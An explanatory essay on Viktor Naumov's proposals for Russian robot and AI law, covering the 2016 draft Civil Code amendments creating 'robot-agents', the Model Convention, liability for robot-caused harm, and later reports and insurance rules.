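# Viktor Naumov and proposals for a Russian law on robots and AI

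## Viktor Naumov and the origin of the draft robot law

Viktor Naumov is a Russian lawyer and legal scholar who works on information law, which deals with data and computer networks. In December 2016 he and a colleague, Vladislav Arkhipov, wrote the first Russian draft law on robotics, a set of amendments to the country's Civil Code. In November 2017 he and another colleague, Andrey Neznamov, wrote a Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, a draft set of international rules. Neither text became law, but both are still useful to anyone who wants to regulate robots because they contain actual clauses, which can be applied to specific cases, for example to work out who would have to pay if a delivery robot knocked somebody down.

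Naumov has worked in both legal practice and research. According to his biography in Legal 500, a directory of law firms, he wrote recommendations on electronic commerce for Russia in 2000 and for a committee of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in 2001. The biography also says that in 2002 he published the first monographs in Russia and its post-Soviet neighbours on the regulation of the internet and of telemedicine, though firms supply these entries, so the claim to be first calls for a little caution. When the robot law was drafted, he was a partner at the international law firm Dentons, where he ran the Russian practice in intellectual property, information technology and telecommunications. He was also a senior researcher in information law at the Institute of State and Law of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and he taught at St Petersburg State University.

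Naumov also headed the working group on cyber-physical systems under the government's Digital Economy programme. Cyber-physical systems, such as robots, use software to sense and act on the physical world. The group had more than 60 experts from more than 50 organisations, according to the slides of a lecture he gave in May 2018, *Challenges to Law in the Age of the Digital Economy* (Naumov, 2018). It was then writing the terms of reference for a study of robot legislation. By that date he was also managing partner of Dentons' St Petersburg office.

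In March 2022 Dentons announced that it would part with its Moscow and St Petersburg offices, which Global Legal Post's *Dentons to spin out 250-strong Russian arm into independent firm* described as a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Dentons' chief executive, Elliott Portnoy, said in a press statement carried by the Law Gazette that the aim was to go on "meeting our legal and ethical obligations". Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2022) reported that the two offices, with 130 lawyers, would become an independent firm, Nextons, on 1 January 2023, and that Dentons planned to keep working with it where sanctions allowed. Naumov stayed with the St Petersburg office, and in 2024 he was its managing partner and a principal researcher at the Institute, according to the author note in Fedotov, Naumov and colleagues (2024), *The Right to Refuse from Digital Technologies*. Before the split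 he was also one of four heads of the team behind a report from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues (2021), *Legal Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

### The commission

Grishin Robotics, a firm that invests in robotics, commissioned Dentons to write the 2016 draft robot law. The press called it the "Grishin law" after the firm's founder, Dmitry Grishin, who also co-founded the Russian internet company Mail.Ru Group. Dentons' Russian lawyers had already written similar concepts for regulating the Internet of Things, 3D printing and virtual worlds, according to a Dentons press release (2017).

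In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Devices in Legal Context*, Arkhipov and Naumov (2017) printed the draft in full and gave their reasons for writing a law on robots when hardly anyone in Russia owned one. They argued that legislators had been late to regulate cars, aviation and the internet, and that Russia's internet rules still looked like a collection of patches after more than fifteen years of mass use. Because technology grows exponentially and good legislation takes years of discussion, they reasoned, lawmakers who waited until harm by robots was a mass problem would act too late.

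They also proposed two signs that the time has come to regulate: the prospect of mass use, and the movement of autonomous devices out of the specialised settings where they started. A sophisticated computer-controlled machine tool may be able to do much the same things as a robot, but it stands behind a fence in a factory, among trained people, and workplace law already covers it. A device with the same abilities on the pavement has no fence between it and the public.

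The second sign seems the better guide, though it weakens one of the authors' examples. They cite a worker killed by a robotic arm at a Volkswagen plant in 2015 and a driver who died in a Tesla on Autopilot. The Tesla was on a public road, which fits their argument, but the robotic arm was in a factory, the sort of closed setting where they consider the problem less urgent. They acknowledge that both deaths happened outside Russia but reply that the gap in the law is much the same everywhere.

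Arkhipov and Naumov deliberately kept the draft to a simplified model that amends only the Civil Code, and left administrative law, information law and a dedicated robotics statute for later. The draft would still let some robots, called "robot-agents", hold property and make contracts in their own name. They conceded that the legal personality of robots was probably not yet a pressing matter in practice, but thought it worth working out ahead of time.

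They also wrote that the text was a starting point for academic and practical debate, and that they did not claim lawmakers could use it as it stood. Some press coverage missed this. The Lawyer Mag's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots* reported that Dentons had helped a government draft regulations and that the Russian government aimed to enact them early the next year. The client was a private company, and the authors' own account gives no sign of a government timetable. The article also reported, believably, that the draft had been sent to Russian scientific and academic institutions for comment.

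No record of the draft being introduced in the State Duma has turned up in the paper, Naumov's later slides or the press coverage, although only the Duma's own database of bills could confirm whether it was introduced. In 2018 Naumov was still describing the draft as the beginning of a discussion. Neznamov's interviewer, in Realnoe Vremya's *We must not allow to destroy mankind*, reported that a different text, the Model Convention, had gone to the Duma, the Foreign Ministry and Russia's representative at the United Nations.

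Two later bills are easy to confuse with the Grishin law. In January 2022 CNA (2022), an American research organisation, relayed a report by the news agency TASS that members of the Federation Council, the upper house, had drafted a bill on relations between robots and people. The bill had its own definition of a robot and sorted robots into four classes of danger. On 8 July 2026 the Duma adopted a bill on support for AI technology. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Denuo, describes it as a framework that mainly offers incentives to developers. Its title and purpose differ from those of the 2016 amendments.

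Arkhipov and Naumov wrote the 2016 draft and are named as its authors in their 2017 paper, Naumov's slides and Arkhipov's Legal 500 biography. No first-hand account lists Neznamov as a co-author of the draft. He and Naumov wrote the Model Convention. The authorship of the two texts is easy to confuse because all three men worked at Dentons, spoke at the same events and appeared in the same publications. In a 2018 press release, Dentons credited both texts to "Dentons lawyers".

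### Robopravo

The convention came out under the name of Robopravo (a Russian contraction of "robot law"), an autonomous non-profit organisation whose full name was the Research Centre for Problems of Regulating Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. A representative of the centre told the business news outlet RBC that it was founded in early 2017 on the initiative of two Dentons employees, Neznamov and Naumov. Neznamov ran the centre.

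On 28 September 2017 Dentons and Robopravo signed a cooperation agreement on the regulation of robotics, AI and other new technologies. The press release described Robopravo as a "virtual platform" for experts, who would draft legal acts, study foreign law and examine particular uses of robots in Russia. On 2 October Robopravo was due to meet with the national association of robotics companies to work on a strategy for state support.

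Its most regular product was a free digest. The November 2017 issue, Robopravo's *Information Bulletin of News and Publications on the Regulation of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is a fair example, with more than fifty pages of press extracts, legal commentary and interviews. It includes the full Model Convention and an invitation to readers to send comments. It also reprints RBC's article on the convention, in which the centre's representative called the Grishin amendments the "push" that led to the convention but insisted that the two texts hardly overlap. The amendments had raised the question of whether Russia needed any laws on robotics beyond changes to the Civil Code, and the convention was an attempt to collect the existing answers from around the world and add a few new ones.

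The digest also shows the centre's close ties to the law firm Dentons and to a Duma committee chairman. Dentons supported the publication, and two of the firm's employees helped to compile it. The centre's St Petersburg address, 32–34 Nevsky Prospect, is also the one Arkhipov and Naumov give as Dentons lawyers in their 2017 paper. The foreword is by Sergei Zhigarev, who chaired the Duma committee on economic policy and industry and sat on Robopravo's expert council. His committee planned to consider the convention in the first half of 2018.

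It is less clear who paid for the convention. Naumov's Legal 500 biography lists the client as the Skolkovo Foundation, the state-backed innovation centre outside Moscow that coordinated legal work for the Digital Economy programme. The biography is the only source for this claim, as neither the RBC article nor the 2018 press release mentions a commission from Skolkovo.

These ties are certainly cause for some concern. Grishin Robotics had money in the industry that the law would regulate, and Dentons stood to gain clients by becoming known as the firm that writes robot law. The label "first in Russia" comes largely from Dentons and the authors. But the draft does not seem written to favour investors. One clause would make the developer or manufacturer of a robot-agent pay for certain harm even if it had done nothing wrong, which a robotics fund is unlikely to have asked for. The ties are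 a reason to check whom each clause favours, which requires some knowledge of the law that the clauses would have changed.

### Persons, things and harm in Russian civil law

The Civil Code is the main Russian statute on private dealings, including ownership, contracts and compensation for damage. Parliament passed it in parts, the first in 1994 and the second in 1996. The 2016 draft would have amended both.

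Part one of the Code distinguishes persons, who hold rights and duties, from objects, mostly things, which those rights concern. A baker can own an oven, sell it, or owe money for it, but the oven can do none of this. The capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name is called legal personality.

A person in this sense need not be human. A company is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and answers for its debts with its own assets. Suppose the baker sets up a company and it orders flour it cannot pay for. The mill can claim the company's oven and the money in its bank account, but as a rule it cannot claim the baker's flat. The company is a person because the law provides for it, not because anyone thinks it has a mind. According to an old theory, the fiction theory, that is all there is to being a legal person. Arkhipov and Naumov had this theory in view when they wrote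 the draft. If parliament can make a person out of a registration entry and some assets, they saw no reason in principle why it could not make a machine a person too.

Their amendments would have added a chapter on robot-agents directly after the Code's chapters on persons. A separate article on robots in general would have gone among the provisions on objects, and under it an ordinary robot would have remained property, as it is now.

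Article 1064, in part two of the Code, by default requires whoever causes harm to pay for it unless they can prove that they were not at fault. A shopkeeper whose sign falls on a passer-by can avoid liability by showing that he fixed and inspected it with proper care. Article 1079 imposes liability without fault for activities that are dangerous even when done carefully, such as driving a car, working with explosives or running high-voltage lines. Russian lawyers call the car or the power line a "source of increased danger". A motorist whose brakes fail the day after a flawless inspection must still compensate a pedestrian he hits. The main defences are force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event that nobody could have prevented, and proof that the victim intended the harm.

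Article 1079 makes the possessor liable, meaning whoever lawfully has the use of the thing, for instance under a lease, even if someone else owns it. If a haulage firm leases a lorry from a bank's leasing arm and the lorry hits a cyclist, the cyclist's claim is against the haulage firm. The distinction could matter a good deal for robots, because a business may well prefer to lease an expensive machine, while the manufacturer, which is neither owner nor possessor, still controls its software remotely.

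The list of dangerous activities in Article 1079 is open-ended, so a Russian court could put a heavy autonomous robot in the same category as a car without a new law. It would be harder to classify a robot vacuum cleaner this way, even if it tripped someone on the stairs.

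## Deciding whether a robot can own property and make contracts

Arkhipov and Naumov proposed that the law treat robots as things but allow an owner to turn some of them into legal persons. Suppose a florist has a robot that goes to the wholesale market every morning, chooses roses, pays for them and brings them back. At present the robot is her property, and a court would most likely treat her as the buyer. Under the 2016 draft, the robot itself could be the buyer, and it would pay with its own money.

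### From property to robot-agent

Article 138 of the draft applies the ordinary rules on property to robots unless legislation provides otherwise. Article 137 of the Civil Code has almost the same wording for animals. A dog's owner can sell it but may not treat it cruelly, and this protection does not make the dog a person. The draft's wording would let parliament add special rules for robots in the same way.

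Under Article 127.1, a robot can become a robot-agent if its design makes it suitable for civil dealings and both its manufacturer and its owner choose that status. The manufacturer enters the model in a state register, and the owner then publicly declares that a particular machine has started work as a robot-agent. From then on, the robot has property separate from its owner's and is liable for its debts with that property. It can acquire rights and duties in its own name and, where a statute allows, take part in a civil case. Until both steps are complete, the robot's actions count as its possessor's.

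Registering models rather than individual machines saves a lot of paperwork but leaves the wholesaler in a weak position. If a limited company wants roses on credit, he can look it up in the state register of companies, and he knows that the law required it to have at least 10,000 roubles of capital. For a robot-agent, he could look up only the model. He would have to learn the rest from the owner's declaration, whose contents the draft leaves to a future statute on robotics. The draft also sets no minimum sum that the owner must give the robot. The florist could comply by giving it enough for one morning's roses, and a wholesaler who had supplied a month's worth on credit could recover very little.

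Article 127.2 would also let a robot-agent own or lease another robot-agent, which seems to make it easy to hide assets behind a chain of machines. As a partial safeguard, if nobody can establish who owns a robot-agent, for instance after a technical fault, the law would treat the last human or company whose title is beyond doubt as the owner. This doesn't help when the chain of ownership is well documented.

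Article 3 of the draft defines a robot broadly, as a device that can act, determine its actions and assess their consequences based on outside information, without full human control. Paragraph 2 excludes programs unless they are part of a separate device built at least partly for autonomous physical action. The draft would therefore not apply if the florist replaced her robot with an AI agent that ordered the same roses through the wholesaler's website, and it would exclude most of today's AI agents for the same reason. A physical test makes sense for rules about collisions on the pavement, but it is hard to see why it should matter for rules about property and contracts.

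The physical test also works badly for a robot whose decisions come from a remote computer. Arkhipov and Naumov noted that robots may have remote or distributed information systems but left the matter to the later statute. If a single AI model on a server controlled a thousand robots, the draft could make each one a person with its own property, and two of them could sign a contract with each other. Ivanova, Arzhilovskiy and Kalashnikov (2025), in *Defining 'robotics' for legal responsibility*, still found no universally accepted definition of robotics.

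### Mandates, settings and the emergency signal

Article 127.4 would let a robot-agent represent its owner or possessor. A florist who wanted her robot to buy flowers, for example, would have to announce publicly that it may buy for her and record this mandate in the robot's information system, with an electronic signature equivalent to a handwritten one. She would also have to let every seller see the mandate and its limits before making a contract. She would then owe the price of any roses the robot bought.

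If those conditions are missing, paragraph 3 treats the robot as acting for itself. If the florist never signed the record and the robot buys 40,000 roubles' worth of roses on credit, as it does every week, the robot now owes the money. The rule has a model in Article 183 of the Civil Code, which normally makes someone who signs a contract for another person without authority personally bound by it, unless the other person later approves it. But a human agent has wages, perhaps a flat, and good reason to check the paperwork beforehand, while a robot has only what its owner gave it. Only the florist could have prevented the mistake, and she may well gain from it because she no longer owes the debt. A safer default would bind the owner unless the seller had clearly agreed to deal with the robot alone.

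Under Article 127.5, the robot's immediate possessor manages it unless the contract with the owner provides otherwise. The rules on a company's highest governing body apply by analogy where they fit. The article defines management as changing the parameters of the robot's program, database or information system, so the florist might cap its spending at 5,000 roubles a day or set it to avoid a certain stall. She could also hire a contractor to do this, at her own risk.

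Paragraph 5 forbids owners and possessors to alter the registered model. A change of functionality does not count as management, and an owner who makes one must stop using the robot until the register shows the change. The line between a setting and a function is clear enough for a machine with fixed software. In a neural network, though, the parameters determine the functions, and a system that keeps learning changes its own parameters. If the florist's robot learns over a season to haggle, it does something that the registered model could not do, even though she has not altered it. The ban also does not cover the manufacturer, who could change thousands of robots overnight with a software update. An owner who wanted to correct the register would probably need the manufacturer's help, because manufacturers register models. The draft has no test for how much change makes a new model.

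The analogy with companies does not extend to Article 127.6. A Russian commercial company may generally do anything the law does not forbid, but robot-agents could engage only in the kinds of activity the government permits, and the government could restrict them further within each kind. It could, for example, allow them only to buy flowers. This makes the proposal much more cautious than the phrase "legal personality for robots" suggests.

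Under Article 127.7, a robot-agent looks after its own interests as far as its design allows, but it must have a sort of emergency button for reporting a legal conflict that it cannot resolve. The other party must be able to use the button too. Once either does, their dealings stop until the robot's last human or corporate owner or possessor steps in. Suppose a florist's robot has a record of ordering 50 roses, but the wholesaler has packed 500. He can press the button and wait for the florist, but she has no deadline for stepping in, and the roses may wilt in the meantime. If he had no good reason to press it, he must pay for the resulting losses, so a seller with a modest complaint might prefer not to.

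Only the owner may represent a robot-agent in court and before the police and other bodies that require a human. A florist who leased her robot would therefore have to ask the leasing company to sue the robot's supplier. The rule also fails if the owner has wrongly taken money out of the robot's funds, because only the owner could bring the robot's claim, and the owner would lose by it. Unlike a company, a robot-agent has no shareholders who could sue on its behalf.

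### Is a company a good model for a robot?

Arkhipov and Naumov borrowed so much from company law because they relied on the centuries-old fiction theory of legal persons. Stepanov (2021), in *Deconstruction of the Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Pope Innocent IV called corporations fictitious persons, which meant, among other things, that the Church could not excommunicate them.

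The theory shows that parliament could make a robot a person, but it gives no reason to do so. Arkhipov and Naumov doubted that the question was pressing yet, and wrote only that parts of it might already have some practical use. They also cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who counted the status of robots as "quasi-agents" or intermediaries among the main legal problems of robotics, since robots keep taking over functions that people used to perform.

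Other Russian lawyers do not seem to have felt much urgency either. *Robotisation: The Dynamics of Legal Regulation* (Tikhomirov and Nanba, 2020) reports a poll taken at a Moscow event for young legal scholars in 2019. When asked what problems arise between humans and machines, 14.6 per cent of respondents chose control over autonomous systems and responsibility for their decisions, while 35.4 per cent chose the protection of personal data. Tikhomirov and Nanba left the robot's status unsettled, calling the robot a "possible subject" and a "real object" of law.

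Stepanov's objections go further into how personality works, and they are directed at the legal theorist Visa Kurki rather than the 2016 draft. Kurki treats personality as a bundle of separate legal positions, and a person or thing may hold only some of them. He sorts AI systems by how far they are liable for their own debts and how far they act in their own name. A trading program at a brokerage does neither, because the firm is the party to every trade. Stepanov notes that the scheme resembles the Civil Code's treatment of children. Parents are liable for harm done by a child under 14, while a child between 14 and 18 is personally liable and the parents cover what the child cannot pay. A robot-agent that buys roses for itself would rank quite high on Kurki's scale, and one that buys them under the florist's mandate would rank much lower.

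Stepanov complains that on this approach almost every hard case depends on context. If "person" means different things in different areas of law, lawyers have to define the smaller positions instead, and Kurki sometimes merely stipulates them. Arkhipov and Naumov could reply that they simply listed the robot-agent's powers rather than deriving them from a general theory. It is harder for them to answer Stepanov's point that some civil sanctions work only against a party that has property to pay with. The draft gives a robot-agent separate property but sets no minimum sum, so this property may amount to very little.

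A company can also achieve much the same result more simply. Stepanov considers a rich man with such a bad reputation that nobody will do business with him. The man sets up a company with substantial capital and puts an AI system in charge of it, so that the company, not the man, is the party to its contracts. Kurki finds support for this arrangement in American law. In Russia, the florist could similarly put the robot and some money into a company, as long as it had a human director. The wholesaler could look the company up in the register. A robot-agent would save her the trouble of running a company, but that is a weak reason to create a new kind of person. A better reason is that recognising robot-agents would make clear that a contract is valid even if no human took part in it. This would fill a gap in the law, though there are other ways to fill it.

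### Electronic persons and the circulation of robots

In February 2017, two months after Arkhipov and Naumov wrote the draft, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to study a number of options, including eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic person" and requiring them to make good any damage they caused. The status might also extend to robots that deal independently with third parties. The Parliament was mainly concerned with compensation, whereas the Russian draft starts from trade.

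The Parliament also linked the status to how advanced a robot was. Under the Russian draft, the robot's maker and owner would decide, so a fairly simple machine could qualify and the most advanced one could remain property. This test is much easier to apply, because an official can check a declaration, while there is no agreed measure of how advanced a robot is. But it lets owners choose legal personality for their robots whenever it suits them, without giving their creditors a say.

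The Parliament later dropped the idea. In an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI, it said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because harm involving them is nearly always the result of somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues cite this passage in their 2021 report.

A Russian draft from the same year, Begishev's *Draft of a Federal Law "On Circulation of Robots and Their Components (Modules)"* (2021), treats robots as goods rather than as agents. It would regulate their development, testing, sale, storage, transport, repair, destruction, import and export, an approach close to that of Russia's law on weapons. Such a law could settle whether the florist may keep her robot and what she must do when she scraps it. Its stated scope does not include contracts that a robot makes, so the Civil Code would presumably still determine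 who bought the roses.

### Naumov's later position

Naumov returned to that question in the 2021 report from the Higher School of Economics (HSE). The report collects research that HSE's institute for digital law did in 2020 on legally significant decisions by AI, liability, contracts, algorithmic transparency and obstacles to investment.

The chapter on contracts starts with a problem in the Civil Code, which defines transactions as acts of citizens and legal persons (Article 153) and a contract as an agreement between persons (Article 420). If the florist's program and the wholesaler's program agreed on a price with no human involved, a court might find no contract. Courts already disagreed about much simpler automation. In 2019 two district courts in Volgograd ruled on similar offers with a gross pricing error, such as a price of one rouble. One court presumed that the seller had intended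 the sale and upheld it. The other found no contract because the parties had never really agreed on a price. Courts were firmer with businesses that blamed their software. In cases about accidental overdrafts, they held that a programming error is not force majeure, and they treated clauses that excused the software's user as void.

Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues proposed that a party who starts to use an AI system should count as having agreed in advance to the contracts it will make, and did not suggest making the program a person. They had precedents in Russia and the United States. Russian drafters produced five bills on electronic commerce between 1999 and 2006, and the versions from 2005 onwards recognised contracts between automated systems outside human control. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law for the states, uses the term "electronic agent" for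 a program that acts without human intervention, and treats it as merely a tool.

For the florist, this would reverse the default in Article 127.4 of the 2016 draft. If the robot bought roses without a signed mandate, the florist would owe the price because she had put the robot to work. The wholesaler would not need to worry about how much money the robot had. The rule would apply equally to a program on a server.

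Advance consent is harder to apply when a system learns. The HSE team acknowledged that such a system may make deals its designers did not have in mind, and proposed mostly evidence and warnings as remedies. They wanted a continuous log of the system's operations that a human could read in a dispute, and notice to everyone involved that they were dealing with AI. They also wanted people to have a quick way out of the contract and a warning before any step they could not undo. In high-risk fields, they proposed starting with a test mode. These measures are sensible, but they do not determine how unusual a purchase must be before the florist's consent no longer covers it, though it presumably covers roses of the wrong colour and not a lorry.

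The report is not entirely consistent on legal personality, perhaps because it combines several studies. The chapter on investment treats AI and robots as objects, on the grounds that law regulates relations between people "as biological beings". Taken literally, this would also deny legal personality to companies. In the chapter on liability, the team advised against legal personality for AI in criminal law "at this stage" and wanted "traditional" legal subjects to answer for harm. Yet the chapter on decisions accepts that an AI system with its own will and interests should count as an independent subject of liability. The chapter on contracts also distinguishes deals that a person makes with the help of AI, which need no change in the law, from deals that an AI system makes independently.

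Naumov has since concentrated on definitions. In *On the Discussion Regarding the Legal Conceptual Framework* (October 2025), he and Gulfia Kamalova of Udmurt State University argue that the law should understand AI as a type of information system with certain characteristics. They consider autonomy and self-learning secondary, though still significant for regulation.

This shifts the emphasis considerably, because the 2016 draft defined a robot partly by the absence of full human control. Russian law already treats an information system as something a person or company operates, so the new definition puts the focus on the operator. It can also cover the software that the 2016 draft left out. But it does not rule out the robot-agent, which also had an information system in the 2016 draft, and the fiction theory would apply to an information system as easily as to a machine.

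Naumov seems to have set aside the idea of a robot-agent without renouncing it. The HSE proposal handles the practical problem of contracts more simply, and neither it nor the 2025 definition requires a new kind of legal person. *Legal Regulation of Legal Relations in the Field of Robotics*, an article published in September 2026, however, concludes that giving technologies legal personality is inadmissible.

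## Deciding who pays when a robot causes harm

When a robot hits a pedestrian, somebody has to pay, whether or not the robot can be a legal person. In the 2016 draft, Article 127.3 covers liability for robot-agents, and an addition to Article 1079 covers liability for dangerous robots in general.

Under paragraph 1 of Article 127.3, a robot-agent's owner and possessor are liable for its actions only up to the property they have transferred to it, much as shareholders have limited liability. Paragraph 2 removes this limit where liability arises from the robot's nature as property, for example when it harms someone through a dangerous activity. In that case, the possessor is liable under Article 1079, regardless of fault and to the full extent of their assets.

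Under paragraph 3, the owner and possessor are exempt from both kinds of liability if they prove that the grounds for it arose from the actions of the robot's developer, manufacturer or maintenance firm. Paragraph 4 makes that party liable even if it was not at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise.

The addition to Article 1079 treats a robot as a source of increased danger if its design or the parameters of its information system make harm more likely because a human cannot fully control it. The wording is nearly the same as a test that Russia's Supreme Court gave lower courts in 2010. That test suits cars and power lines, but it is less helpful for robots because the draft defines every robot as a device that acts without full human control. Whether a robot qualifies therefore depends on whether harm is "more likely", and Arkhipov and Naumov set no threshold of weight, speed or accident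 record for deciding this.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a courier firm owns and operates a delivery robot-agent and has given it 500,000 roubles. The robot rents parcel lockers in its own name and runs up a debt of 800,000 roubles. It then knocks down a pedestrian, whose damages also come to 800,000 roubles.

The locker company can take the robot's 500,000 roubles but cannot recover the other 300,000, because the courier firm is liable only up to what it handed over to the robot. If the robot is a source of increased danger, however, the firm owes the pedestrian the full 800,000 roubles from its own assets, even though the locker company has already taken all the robot's money.

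Now suppose a badly made brake caused the collision. If the firm can prove this, it owes the pedestrian nothing. The manufacturer owes her 800,000 roubles, however careful its quality checks were.

| Invented case (roubles) | From the robot's funds | From the courier firm | From the manufacturer | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract debt of 800,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Injury by a dangerous robot | 0 | 800,000 | 0 | 0 |
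| Same injury, firm proves a manufacturing defect | 0 | 0 | 800,000 | 0 |
| Same defect, manufacturer has no assets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800,000 |
| Injury by a robot that is not a source of increased danger, funds already gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800,000 |

If the robot was too light and slow to count as dangerous, the pedestrian could get nothing, because the limit in paragraph 1 covers injury claims as well as contracts. She and the locker company would compete for the same 500,000 roubles, and the draft has no insolvency procedure for robot-agents. When a Russian company is wound up, personal injury claims rank ahead of trade debts. If the same order applied here, she would get all the money, provided she claimed in time. Otherwise her best hope would be to prove that the courier firm was itself at fault, for example by sending the robot out with a broken sensor.

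### Where the rules fail

It is reasonable to treat the locker company worse than the pedestrian, because it chose to deal with the robot and could have asked for payment in advance or a guarantee from the courier firm, while she had no chance to negotiate. But Russian insolvency law can make the people who control a company pay its debts if they caused its bankruptcy, and the draft has no equivalent for robot-agents. If the courier firm withdrew the 500,000 roubles the day before the locker bill fell due, the locker company would have to fall back on general rules, such as the ban on abuse of rights.

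The defence in paragraph 3 is harder to justify. At present, the possessor of a dangerous thing pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The possessor of a robot-agent would instead not be liable, and the pedestrian could claim only from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer were insolvent, she would get nothing, and if it were abroad, she might have to sue or enforce a judgment there. The courier firm chose the manufacturer and earns money from the robot, so it is much better placed to carry that risk. The law could easily make the firm pay first and recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards.

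The defence also applies only to robot-agents. If the firm had never declared its robot a robot-agent, Article 1079 would apply, and a faulty brake would not excuse the firm. The owner of a registered model could therefore reduce its liability to future victims by publicly declaring the robot a robot-agent.

The draft would also give victims a way to claim against manufacturers that does not depend on fault. The Civil Code already makes manufacturers and sellers liable without fault for defective goods, but only if the goods were bought for consumer use. A courier firm buys its robots for business, so without the draft the pedestrian would normally have to base a claim against the manufacturer on fault.

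Developers could fairly object that paragraph 3 covers contracts as well as injuries. If a software error led the robot to rent a hundred lockers instead of ten, the developer might owe the locker company the whole 800,000 roubles, although the two had never dealt with each other. Developers would probably struggle to price software on those terms. Maintenance firms would face the same liability, which gives the courier firm a reason to hand its repairs to a separate company with few assets.

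The cause of harm is especially hard to prove when a robot learns. Suppose a delivery robot learned to cut across a cycle lane because this shortened its deliveries. The developer chose the learning method, the courier firm set the routes and delivery times, and a maintenance company may have installed an update just before the behaviour appeared. The draft puts the burden of proof on the owner and possessor, which protects the pedestrian when nobody can tell what went wrong. But to escape liability they have to prove only that the developer's "actions" led to the harm, and the draft does not mention a defect. If "actions" is read broadly, the courier firm would nearly always escape, because almost everything a robot does results from how somebody developed it. On a narrow reading, the firm would need to find a specific error, probably in logs that the developer holds and that the draft does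 not require it to share.

It is also unclear who owns the 500,000 roubles. Under Article 127.1 they are the robot's separate property, while Article 127.3 refers to property that the owner or possessor still owns and the robot only holds or uses. Russian law already has a similar arrangement in the state unitary enterprise, which runs property that the state owns. If the roubles now belong to the robot, however, the owner's liability adds either nothing or another 500,000 roubles, and in the second case the locker company recovers in full. The draft does not settle who owns what the robot earns, or whether its creditors can seize the machine itself. A company's creditors can seize its van, but the courier firm owns the robot, and the machine is unlikely to count as property that the firm handed over to the robot.

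The locker company might even gain if the state removed the robot's model from the register, because the owner would then be liable to third parties for the robot's actions with no stated limit. It is uncertain whether this liability would include debts the robot already had.

The most serious loophole appears when one robot-agent possesses another. Under the addition to Article 1079, the robot in possession is liable without fault for harm from dangerous activity. Suppose the courier firm leases the delivery robot to a depot robot that holds 20,000 roubles. After the collision, the depot robot owes the pedestrian 800,000 roubles, but the firm is liable for the depot robot's debt only up to the 20,000 it handed over. The firm would have escaped nearly all its liability by registering a contract with its own machine. A court might refuse to accept this, but the law could prevent it by requiring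 the possessor of a dangerous robot to be a human or a company.

### The 2021 proposals

The liability chapter of the 2021 HSE report is joint work, so its proposals are not necessarily Naumov's own. Naumov, Chekhovskaya and colleagues found that the great majority of the countries they studied had no special rules on harm caused by AI. Some had rules for automated vehicles, and others only required such vehicles to have liability insurance.

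The team considered how far existing rules could apply by analogy. A delivery robot resembles a dog in that it perceives its surroundings and acts without waiting for its owner. It also resembles an employee, whose employer pays for harm done in the course of the job. The team also compared robots to children, who are fairly unpredictable but open to influence. However, it noted that developers may have only limited influence over an AI system.

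These analogies would make different people liable. The courier firm is the robot's owner and something like its employer, but the developer is more like its parent. The comparison with employees fits the firm's business best, but an employer is normally liable only if the employee was at fault, and it is unclear what fault would mean for a robot.

If the law treats AI only as an object, the report recommends spreading liability over the system's life cycle, from development through operation to disposal. Whoever bears the risk of operating the system or benefits directly from it, in the example the courier firm, should be mainly liable. Manufacturers should answer for production defects, and users for choosing technology unsuited to the task or breaking the rules on supervision and maintenance. The more control someone has over the system, the greater their liability should be. The principles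 do not settle whether the pedestrian could sue the firm over a faulty brake and leave the firm to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The team also proposed a balanced set of immunities for developers, at least in the early stages, along with compulsory liability insurance and the registration of AI systems. This differed considerably from the 2016 draft, which made developers liable without fault. An immunity takes a claim away from the victim, so the proposal would protect victims only as well as the insurance does. The report does not specify which claims developers would be immune from. The immunities are also in tension with another of its principles, that a high degree of autonomy must not reduce the liability of developers and manufacturers.

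The report is more specific about insurance. Whoever permanently controls the system's use would have to buy a policy, but only for high-risk uses. A maximum payout would protect insurers, who have little accident history to use in calculating premiums. A compensation fund would help victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect. For example, if the courier firm's policy covered only 500,000 roubles, the pedestrian would claim the other 300,000 from the firm, or from the fund if the firm could not pay.

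The team's rules on evidence would help most in the case of the robot that learned to cross the cycle lane. Systems would have to allow access to the operating data that show what caused an accident, and destroying the data would be an offence, possibly a criminal one. If nobody could access the data, the court would interpret the facts in the victim's favour, which would give the developer good reason to keep its logs.

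Criminal liability would fall only on humans, because existing criminal law is built around them. The team discussed a case in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The authorities investigated the safety operator but took no action against the company. The team accepted that someone who has a duty to supervise a system and could have prevented the harm may be held liable instead of the manufacturer or developer. If a delivery robot had no supervisor, a prosecutor would have to find a person whose earlier carelessness, for instance in design or maintenance, amounted to a crime.

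### Compulsory insurance in experimental regimes

Russia adopted part of the insurance idea in July 2024, when Federal Law 169-FZ amended the 2020 law on experimental legal regimes. These regimes let selected organisations test digital innovations under special rules for a limited time and territory. Driverless vehicles and telemedicine already had such regimes. Companies and sole traders that take part must now insure their liability for harm to other people's life, health or property, including harm caused by AI. This requirement took effect on 5 January 2025, according to Garant's *A special recording procedure for certain securities will be in effect* (2025).

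The law requires compensation even when a participant acted lawfully, as the law firm Zuykov noted in its *AI News Digest* (2024). If AI causes harm within a regime, the regulator must appoint a commission, which may include business representatives and outside experts. The commission examines the extent and circumstances of the harm, including technical failures and mistakes in development or deployment, and advises on prevention. According to Garant, its conclusion can lead the authorities to suspend the participant's status. The pedestrian could hardly afford such an investigation herself, so an official inquiry into the robot could be worth nearly as much to her as the insurance.

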